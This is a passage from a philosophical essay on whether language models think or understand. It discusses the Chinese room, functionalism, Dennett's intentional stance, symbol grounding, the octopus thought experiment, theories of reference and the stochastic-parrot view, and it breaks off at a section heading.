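Recent writers disagree about how much of the argument holds. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) accepts that Searle's point applies to language models, because they did not build their knowledge from their own experience. It examines whether better training in arithmetic procedures could overcome this limitation. If Searle was right, such training couldn't, because the man in the room already carries out every step correctly without understanding Chinese.

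Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words have no literal meaning, because words need certain intentions behind them and a model can't plausibly have the right ones. This goes further than Searle, who allowed that the symbols leaving the room have a borrowed meaning for the people who read them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still learn true things from a model's output. Someone who thinks a trained model could have the right intentions will reject their second premise, and Searle's room doesn't settle that dispute, because the dispute is about the model's intentions, not those of the man in the room.

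The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, warns that if machines use language as well as people do in every context, "real" understanding may become undetectable and make no difference to anything. This is a serious problem for Searle if conversation is the only evidence, but less so if we can also study how a system produces its answers, as we did with Block's machine. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder suggested in 2023 that chatbots understand some things the way people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions with the equations but without a deep grasp of why they hold.

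In 2024 someone asked ChatGPT whether it understood English words, and it answered yes. It also answered yes when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, and added that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is good evidence about what the model understood, because its training shaped its answers about itself. The man in Searle's room could also hand out either answer without knowing which one he had given. The encyclopedia treats the contradiction as a sign that the technology was "not there yet".

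## Functionalism and the claim that organisation makes a mind

Many of Searle's critics are functionalists. They hold that something is a belief, a desire or a thought because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other inner states. Many ordinary words also apply to things because of what those things do. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) gives the example of a carburettor, which can be brass or plastic as long as it mixes petrol with air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) gives the example of a forklift. Before there were machines, only people and animals lifted things, but nobody denies that a forklift really lifts.

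### A vending machine with two states

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block explains causal roles with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins and has two inner states.

| Coin | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

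If you put two nickels into a machine in S1, the first only moves it to S2, and the second gets you a Coke. The table doesn't specify what S2 is made of. It could be a raised lever, an electric charge or a clerk who remembers that you have paid five cents.

This looks circular, because the definition of S1 mentions S2 and the definition of S2 mentions S1. Functionalists get round the problem by defining all the states at once. A machine is in S1 if and only if

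there are two states, A and B, that are related to each other, to the coins and to the Cokes as in the table, and the machine is in A.

This definition mentions only coins, Cokes and how the states are connected. Nobody thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but functionalists claim that a much more complicated definition of the same kind, with sights and sounds as inputs instead of coins, and bodily movements as outputs instead of Cokes, would capture what it is to want a drink or to believe that the shop is closed.

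Behaviourists also define mental states through inputs and outputs, but they leave out the connections between inner states. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when somebody offers it. But a person who wants an ice cream won't take it if she thinks it is axle grease, or if her desire to lose weight is stronger. The definition therefore has to mention her other beliefs and desires, which only functionalism allows. The behaviourist Gilbert Ryle compared having a mental state to being brittle. He thought a glass's brittleness was just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Functionalists, by contrast, think a belief is a real state that causes what people do.

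Two machines can behave identically and have different organisations. Suppose we add a third state, S3, that responds to nickels exactly as S1 does. A dime moves the machine from S1 to S3 or from S3 back to S1, and produces a Coke either way. No sequence of coins would distinguish this machine from the original, but its table is different.

### The argument from different bodies

In the 1960s Putnam used the variety of possible minds to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state.

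1. Creatures with very different bodies could share a mental state. A human, an octopus and a Martian might all want food.
2. There is no physical state that all of these creatures, and only they, would have in common.
3. So wanting food is not a particular physical state.
4. What they do have in common is a state with the same causal role.
5. So wanting food is having a state with that role, and a machine could have one too.

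Block warns that premise 2 needs more support than the fact that the creatures are made of different materials, because different materials can share a physical property. Wood and metal, for example, have the same temperature when their molecules have the same average kinetic energy. But nobody has suggested a plausible physical property that everything with a given causal role would share. Even S2 can be a lever in one Coke machine and an electric charge in another.

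Step 5 is harder to defend. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes multiple realisability, where different things can play the same role, from substrate independence, where any material will do. Wings can be made of feathers, skin or aluminium, but not of smoke. It adds that multiple realisability comes automatically with describing a system in less detail. If we group every device that carries out some algorithm, the group will contain different kinds of device. That doesn't show whether thinking belongs at this level of description, and Searle denied that it does. He could accept steps 1 to 3, since he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might think.

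### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Pylyshyn's story about surgeons who replace your brain cells with chips gives a more direct reason to think that organisation is enough for a mind. The version relevant here concerns meaning and thought, not what experiences feel like.

1. At the moment, you mean something when you say "hamburger".
2. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old cell did, so the rest of your brain carries on as before.
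3. Replacing a single cell in this way can't stop you from meaning what you say.
4. So you will still mean it when there are only chips left.

One objection is that small changes can add up, just as a man can go bald even though losing any single hair doesn't make him bald. Perhaps your words would gradually lose their meaning in the same way. But people who lose the meaning of a word through brain damage make mistakes with it, and you would make none. Halfway through the operation, you would still send back a fishcake if you had ordered a hamburger, and you would still correct someone who thought hamburgers were made of ham. If you wondered whether you still knew what a hamburger was, you would reach the same answer by the same steps as before. Searle could insist that the meaning had gone, but then meaning would play no part in explaining what anyone says or infers.

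Another objection is that no chip could satisfy premise 2, because brain cells do much more than pass on signals. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar mentions the view that only biological material can perform the functions some mental states require. If that is true, silicon brains won't think, because they can't perform those functions. A functionalist can accept that explanation.

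I think the argument makes it hard to deny that some machine could think. But that machine is a cell-by-cell copy of a human brain, which a language model is not.

### A billion people with radios

In his best-known objection to functionalism, Block describes a system that seems to have the right organisation but no mind. He supposes that a machine table, like the Coke machine's but far larger, describes you. He then imagines a body like yours that takes its instructions by radio from the people of China, who then numbered about a billion. Each person is responsible for one square of the table. Satellites display the system's current state as a letter that everyone can see. One person's job might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the body acts just as you would.

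Putnam had tried to rule out such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain can't consist of parts that could each feel pain by themselves. Block replied by imagining a distant part of the universe where people much smaller than our electrons fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. You settle there, and as you eat and breathe, the ships gradually replace the matter in your body. Block thought you would be no less able to think or feel pain, although you would now consist of billions of crewed ships. Under Putnam's rule, however, you couldn't feel pain. Functionalists can welcome this example, because it is another case in which replacing a thinker's parts leaves the thinking intact.

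Block thought the two cases differ because the spaceships change nothing that a psychologist or neurologist could detect, while the radio system may have nothing in common with your psychology apart from its table. He concluded that our doubts about the radio system are reasonable.

A billion people are also too few. With one square each, they can cover at most a billion states, and a system that remembers the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions needs 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. A nation could not simulate anyone this way for an hour. Block said his argument requires only that such a system is possible in principle, so he could add more people. But then our intuition is about something much smaller than the system in question, as it is with the Chinese room.

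Block's doubts were mainly about experience. He called his argument the "Absent Qualia Argument", "qualia" being the philosophers' word for what experiences feel like. Someone could agree that nobody would feel pain when the artificial body stubbed its toe and still think the system could work out a train timetable. The example counts against machine intelligence only if thinking requires feeling.

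### Too many minds or too few

Functionalists have to specify the causal role that defines each mental state. Block argued that they will always either attribute minds to things that lack them, which he called liberalism, or deny minds to things that have them, which he called chauvinism.

In a very simple functionalist theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "Ouch" and two inner states connected in this way. Under the theory, the machine would be in pain when its skin was damaged. A much better theory might avoid this result, but one that took every detail from the scientific psychology of humans would exclude any Martians who reasoned perfectly well by other methods.

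The same problem arises for inputs and outputs. If the definition requires signals in human nerves, nothing without such nerves can have a mind. If it allows inputs and outputs of any kind, too many things might count as having minds.

I think this is a serious difficulty for a functionalist theory of pain or of human psychology as a whole, but a less serious one for a theory of intelligence. We count chess players, octopuses and perhaps Martians as intelligent without expecting them to think alike. A theory could require a system to store information, combine it in new ways and correct its mistakes, without requiring it to forget things at the rate humans do. No complete list of such requirements has been accepted by most philosophers.

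Any such list also depends on how finely the role is described. At a coarse level, the Coke machines with two and three states are the same, because both keep track of whether you have paid five cents. At a finer level, they differ. The same choice arises for people and computers, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the possibilities as a continuum. At one end, a model of a person has to match only the person's outputs. At the other, the only adequate model is another person, or preferably the same person, a point the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a colleague made jokingly about cats.

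### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs without first specifying their inner role. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act rationally on that basis. The intentional stance is the practical one to take when playing against a chess computer, because nobody can calculate what its circuits will do, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will try to save its queen.

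In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Dennett's claim that any system we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Dennett also required that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This rules out thermometers, because we can explain what a thermometer does just as well by describing it as a tube of mercury.

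Dennett argued that a pattern can be real even if nothing in the underlying mechanism corresponds to it neatly, so beliefs need not be merely a useful fiction. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. No rule mentions movement, but a pattern of five cells called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who notices this can predict where the glider will be without calculating every cell. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points out that beliefs and desires are much messier underneath than anything in the Game of Life. On Dennett's view, they are still real if attributing them lets us make predictions that would otherwise take more effort.

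Dennett also used the phrase "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and a Turing machine can add one to a number without knowing what numbers are. Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and was made up of many such competences working together. This idea explains how understanding could come from parts that have none, but it doesn't determine how much a particular machine has. The phrase therefore doesn't prove that language models understand nothing, though people sometimes quote it as if it did.

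### Back to the machine that looks up its answers

Interpretationism and standard functionalism can imply different things about Block's lookup-table machine. We could predict its conversation very well by assuming it has Aunt Bertha's beliefs, so it passes Dennett's test for a believer unless we add his condition about exponential search.

Most functionalists say that the lookup machine has no mind. Pelczar describes a version that controls a whole body with spreadsheets. Each row matches an input to an output and to the number of the spreadsheet to open next. This is a machine table like the Coke machine's, so the lookup machine does have some inner states, but it lacks separate states for separate beliefs. If you believe that Paris is in France, the same belief helps you book a train, choose a wine and answer a quiz question. In the lookup machine, each of these replies has its own entry,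 and nothing connects them. Functionalists can therefore exclude it if they require beliefs to combine and recombine, but not if they require only some suitable table.

Pelczar himself thinks the machine would believe and reason as we do. He argues as follows.

1. Our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for our intelligent-looking behaviour.
2. The features primarily responsible for that behaviour are the ways in which our brains' outputs depend on their inputs.
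3. So those input-output features are our cognitive features.

Pelczar also thinks the machine's inefficiency is irrelevant. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but they still regulate it. That is a good reply to anyone who makes efficiency part of the definition of thought. Premise 2 is less convincing. The way outputs depend on inputs needs explaining, just as the brittleness of a glass does, and the explanation lies in the processes between input and output. Pelczar challenges his opponents to say why those processes should matter to thinking. I think they can reasonably point to the way a single belief contributes to many different inferences.

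### What this means for language models

Functionalism implies that a machine with the right organisation thinks, but not that any particular language model has that organisation. People on both sides often miss this. Da Pelo and colleagues, for example, criticise AI researchers for a "functionalist" habit of treating matching outputs as proof of matching minds. Their target is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues found that, in some comparisons, models without this training predicted people's choices in a standard experiment about as well as Centaur, having only received information about how the task worked. This is a good reason not to infer human-like processes from Centaur's success. But a functionalist in the philosophers' sense would agree, because two systems can produce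 the same outputs without their internal states playing the same roles.

An interpretationist needs to know whether beliefs and desires predict what a model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this for beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment had produced the higher result. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. One kind of question offered a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. A model that gives the event a probability of p should expect to gain if

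p · r > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 2, it should accept the bet if p is more than one third. Other questions gave that threshold directly or made a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, so the right choice was the same.

Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some questions to estimate a single number, its degree of belief, and then predicted its other answers from that number. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and often required more confidence when a question took the form of a bet. So assuming a single belief does make sense of many different answers from a strong model, at least for simple decisions about yes-or-no facts. But the test measures only behaviour, so a lookup-table machine that copied a consistent person would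 also pass. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

The evidence about desires is less clear. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town whose characters are language models with files of memories and goals. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. Those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), make a similar point about agents that write software, but they note that the goals come from the user's instructions and that many agents begin each session with no memory of the last.

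They think the most serious problem is instability, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. One of their replies is that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder found some support for this in two models. When a model reasoned about the same case several times before estimating a probability, about half the variation in its estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. People also change their minds after thinking something through, so this kind of variation doesn't show that a model has no beliefs.

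A standard functionalist also needs evidence about what happens inside the model. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums by tapping its hoof. Investigators found that its success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because the horse was reading people's unintended cues. Grzankowski thinks researchers at Microsoft were too quick to infer intelligence from GPT-4's answers. We can trust a reasoning test on a child partly because we know that a child's brain is like an adult's, but we have no such knowledge about a language model.

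*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions that an inner state should meet to count as a belief. These states should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, fit together logically, occur across different subjects and help to produce the output. For instance, if a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the same inner state should be active when it plans a holiday and when it corrects a geography essay. The lookup-table machine would fail the last two conditions even if it talked about Paris convincingly.

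Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that research on the inner workings of language models has already found states that play the same causal roles as human concepts. She concludes that we can't dismiss the idea that these models think, though she accepts that we don't yet know how similar their thinking is to ours. Her claim that the roles are the same seems too strong to me, because a human belief also guides perception and bodily action, and a state that helps produce text may play only part of that role. Whether that part is enough depends on how much detail the theory includes in the role, so two functionalists could agree about everything inside a model and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

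*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a middle position, cautiously attributing beliefs and desires to language models because these states may require much less than consciousness does. It acknowledges that theories of belief that require so little might be false. Lin would use words like "belief" and "desire" only for carefully specified functional roles, and denies that present models have unified beliefs or intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and finds no strong evidence that the models' states are really about anything. It argues that even if a model's words correspond to things in the world, that doesn't show that the model has a mind.

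## Whether words learned from text refer to anything

Philosophers say that a word refers to what it stands for, as "elm" refers to elms. A belief about Paris must likewise refer to Paris, whatever role it plays inside a system. People have visited the city or talked to others who have, but a language model trained only on text has received only words. The argument that such a model's words refer to nothing goes back to a thought experiment about a dictionary.

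### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined having to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You look up one string of characters, find several others, look those up, and never reach anything you understand. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their own language and knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even if they read all of Chinese literature, and a language model is in nearly the same position.

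Not every word needs its own connection to the world, though. If you can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and someone tells you that a zebra is a horse with stripes, you can identify a zebra the first time you see one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the circle of definitions ends once a learner knows enough of the defining words by some other means, and examines how many words that requires.

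Harnad criticized symbolic AI, meaning programs like Schank's that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad, unlike Searle, didn't extend his criticism to neural networks and hoped to solve the problem. He suggested that a network could learn which features of an image distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, and so connect the word "horse" to horses. A language model is a neural network too, but if it receives only text, it has no images to learn from. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore says that a similar problem arises for it.

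### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about language models. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. If someone says "Open the window!", e is the string of words and i is roughly the request that you open a particular window. Understanding the expression means working out i from e.

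1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. Training on text gives a model only form.
3. A system that has only form can't learn how form relates to anything else.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

In their example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

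The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier replies made sense only because A gave them meaning.

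Bender and Koller's argument was only about systems trained to predict text. When they described the bear attack to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't strictly refute the argument, because developers also train chatbots on human ratings and often on pictures. But chatbots still get most of their information about bears and sticks from text, so the example is much less convincing than it was.

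Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus could keep giving good answers without learning any meaning only if it memorised infinitely many messages and responses, because people always have new things to say. Shieber's calculation rules that out for any real machine. So a model that gives good answers to new questions has learned something more useful than a list of responses. It may have learned some of what the words mean, or it may be doing something else that Bender and Koller didn't consider.

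Specialists were divided even before ChatGPT came out. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the first premise. They think a word gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, the way its concept is connected to other concepts. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there couldn't be one. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent instead of paper. We would still call these things stamps, because you pay for them and attach them to letters to get them delivered. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are,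 but f = m · a still means something to them, because it relates force and mass to each other and to acceleration.

On this view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means. It doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it might know that they grow on trees and that people eat them. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O. These people are also missing part of a concept, but "water" still means something to them.

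Bender and Koller didn't claim that every meaningful word must stand for a real thing, which is the idea the examples count against. They allowed that what lies outside language might be a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, and such a world could contain a perpetual motion machine. They would object that the octopus has no way to find out what the speaker has in mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the philosophers who think that language models' words are meaningless, raise a harder problem for the conceptual-role view. The word "and" has a simple role, since "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. An electronic component called an AND-gate follows the same pattern, producing a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. But the gate isn't saying that two things are true, so the pattern alone doesn't determine what its parts stand for.

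A rich vocabulary leaves fewer possible interpretations than one small word, but it can still leave more than one. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water". Putnam argued that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If he was right, a word's conceptual role can't fully determine what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they count reference as one optional part of meaning that matters for some words and not for others.

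### What the world leaves in the text

Premise 2 is true in the sense that a text file doesn't contain the objects it describes, such as coconuts. But people write things down because of what they have seen, done and thought, so the patterns in their writing depend partly on the world. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. The measurements don't contain gravity, but they depend on it because it affects how the moon moves. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, because one can sometimes learn about a cause from its effects alone.

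Some evidence suggests that models do this. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models trained only on text arranged colour words internally in a way that matched how colours are related in human vision. In another study, researchers described a grid to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of what words such as "left" or "north" meant there. GPT-3 could then use direction words that weren't in the examples. It could still do so after the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not after they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned from text how the directions are related, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid. Similarly, a few grounded words make others usable for Harnad's learner.

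Text also leaves out things that are too obvious to mention. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could predict that the person would expect chocolate, but it often failed to change its answer when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that models made far fewer of these mistakes when the story explained what a transparent bag lets you see. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that the models had trouble inferring this because they had never seen a transparent bag. The example involves an old model, and a little more text could fix the mistake.

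The structure of text, however rich, may not determine what the text is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language called English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had exactly the same statistics as English ones, training on either would produce the same model with the same outputs, so nothing inside the model could determine that "coconut" refers to coconuts. But in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, nothing inside people's heads determines that "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ either. The word's history on each planet determines what it refers to, and the history of words in a language model might do the same.

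### Elms, ants and Peano

Putnam thought that most people can't tell an elm from a beech. Suppose one of them points to an elm and says, "This is a beech." She has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though she can't identify one. She uses the word for whatever tree the experts use it for, and speakers connected it to those trees long before she learned it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out Kripke's similar account of names. A name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that starts with the thing it names, and someone at the end of the chain can use it to refer to that thing even if most of her beliefs about it are wrong.

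Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks have no meaning. They then imagine that a student called Luke texts you the same sentence after reading it in a very short article, the only thing he has ever seen about Peano. Gödel proved that result, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. Luke still refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

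A language model also gets the name from such people. Its training data contains more than shapes, since people have already used the words in it to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the model's words might refer even if it can't discover what they refer to. This doesn't contradict everything Bender and Koller said, since they were asking whether a model could learn the relation between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words have that relation to things.

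Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must require very little, because young children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. They don't claim to know whether language models have even this minimal intention.

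Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words learned from text don't refer to anything. One of their reasons is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could amount to intending one and not the other. But the model only starts with the same vector for both senses, and its later layers give them different vectors. That difference might not be an intention, but it is relevant because it affects what the model writes next.

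Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other main reason is that training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any intentions it had would be about tokens. This reason is less convincing because it assumes that a system's intentions must match its training objective.

Words can have meaning even if whatever produced them intended nothing. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, but only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. A language model writes new sentences, and they think readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote them. Even so, if a model writes that elms have rough leaves, botanists can check whether this is true by looking at elms. Denying that the model's words are about those trees would require a special reason, and the reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give depends on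 their claim that models lack the right intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen finish by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to converse, and one day he writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that Izzy can refer to things he has never seen. If so, being cut off from the world doesn't prevent reference. But a sceptic can say that we believe Izzy means what he writes because he is a human being who wants to get out.

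### Pictures, code and tools

Many leading models now process images and sound as well as text, so premise 2 is not true of them. Bender and Koller considered a model that learned from English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two, and thought it would be unable to say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. But they agreed that a system might learn meaning from additional data, such as photos paired with text, to the extent that the data shows what speakers are trying to communicate. A captioned photo of a dog does show this to some extent. Training on captioned photos is also the kind of training Harnad proposed, in which a network receives images and feedback about their names.

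Training models on pictures has helped less than expected with some words. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models trained on images and text have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that many such problems persist in 2026. A model might therefore connect the word "dog" to dogs well but connect "under" poorly to the relation it stands for.

Running code gives a model a different kind of contact with what symbols refer to. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on Java programs would not learn what the programs do, because it would never see their inputs and outputs. They conceded that public code includes tests which specify the right output for a given input, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding". A coding agent has more grounding because it can run a program and see the result. For example, an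 agent that deletes a file and then tries to open it gets an error.

*Agentic Large Language Models* argues that this weakens the octopus argument, with some reservations. The feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers use it for further training. Nobody seems to have tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words involved. Getting feedback as text matters less for some words than for others. Bender and Koller themselves counted computer file systems among the things outside language that people can talk about, and an agent can create, rename and delete files directly. It has no such contact with rain when it reads a weather report.

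One reply from defenders of the original argument is Searle's answer to the suggestion of putting a computer in a robot. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up his answer as the claim that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". But the brain also gets only nerve impulses from the eyes, so this reply is no stronger here than it was for the robot.

A better reply is that the model's sensory contact with the world is still too limited. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, and suggests that regularities in language on such a large scale partly make up for what the model lacks. But he still thinks it has no direct connection, through senses and movement, between its words and the things they stand for. In 1990 he required a system to recognise, sort and describe the things its symbols refer to about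 as well as people can, which he expected to involve motor skills. A chatbot that can label photos meets part of that standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a third reply, which requires intentions instead of sensory contact, so adding a camera wouldn't satisfy them.

### Referring without understanding

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words may refer, it doesn't follow that the model understands them. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and the person who confuses elms with beeches can refer to both. If reference comes from a word's history, it is very easy to acquire, and a model that wrote nonsense about elms might still be referring to them.

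Understanding doesn't guarantee reference either. An engineer can understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine" well enough to explain why every proposed design fails, although the phrase refers to nothing. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, give one definition of understanding that requires only performing a task at least as well as a human expert, and another that adds conscious experience, but neither mentions reference. A model could therefore have inherited the word "elm" from us, along with its connection to the trees, but how much it understood about elms would depend on what it could do with the word.

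## What language models compute when they predict text

Many people who say that language models understand nothing think that the models only reproduce statistical patterns in their training text. The best-known phrase for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, relying on how probable each combination is and never on what the words mean.

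Lin points out that this was one part of a critique that also covered the size of the models, the origins of their data and the harm synthetic text can do. But people now use the phrase as a complete theory of language models, often adding that a model is "only predicting the next token".

### From the training objective to the mechanism

As an argument, the statistical form of the mimicry view looks like this.

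1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. So the model works by using statistics about which tokens tend to occur together.
3. A system that works in this way understands nothing.
4. So language models understand nothing.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only with the unstated premise that a training objective determines what kind of mechanism meets it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues similarly draw a conclusion about what happens inside a model from facts about its training. They write that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

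People can reach the same answers by different methods. If a teacher marks only the answers, a pupil who has memorised the multiplication table gets the same marks as one who has learned how to multiply. The teacher can tell them apart by asking for a product that isn't in the table, or by finding out how each pupil got the answers.

Some programs work exactly as step 2 describes. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows the previous few words, so it might predict "dog" after "The best pet is a" because "dog" came next more often than "cat" did. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the view that language models work this way to Block's lookup-table machine. They accept that language models learn some statistics of this kind and memorise some passages word for word, but they say the models do more than that.

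A language model's output is a set of probabilities, but the form of the output doesn't show how the model computed it. A weather forecast is also a probability, and forecasters get it from equations about air pressure and heat as well as from records of past weather.

### The comparison with natural selection

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it produced brains that can do algebra and even choose celibacy, as monks do. Someone solving an equation is really doing algebra, with no thought of having children, even though selection for reproduction shaped her brain.

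The essay concedes that the comparison is slightly off because it mixes two levels. Evolution is more like the company that designs a model, and next-token prediction is closer to learning within a single brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting the errors.

The comparison with natural selection shows that a simple objective can lead to thought, but not that it has done so in language models. Natural selection produced mathematicians, and it also produced ferns, which reproduce without thinking. An objective also restricts what a model learns. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it to predict text.

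To find out what a particular model learned, someone has to examine its internal calculations. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

### A board that the model never saw

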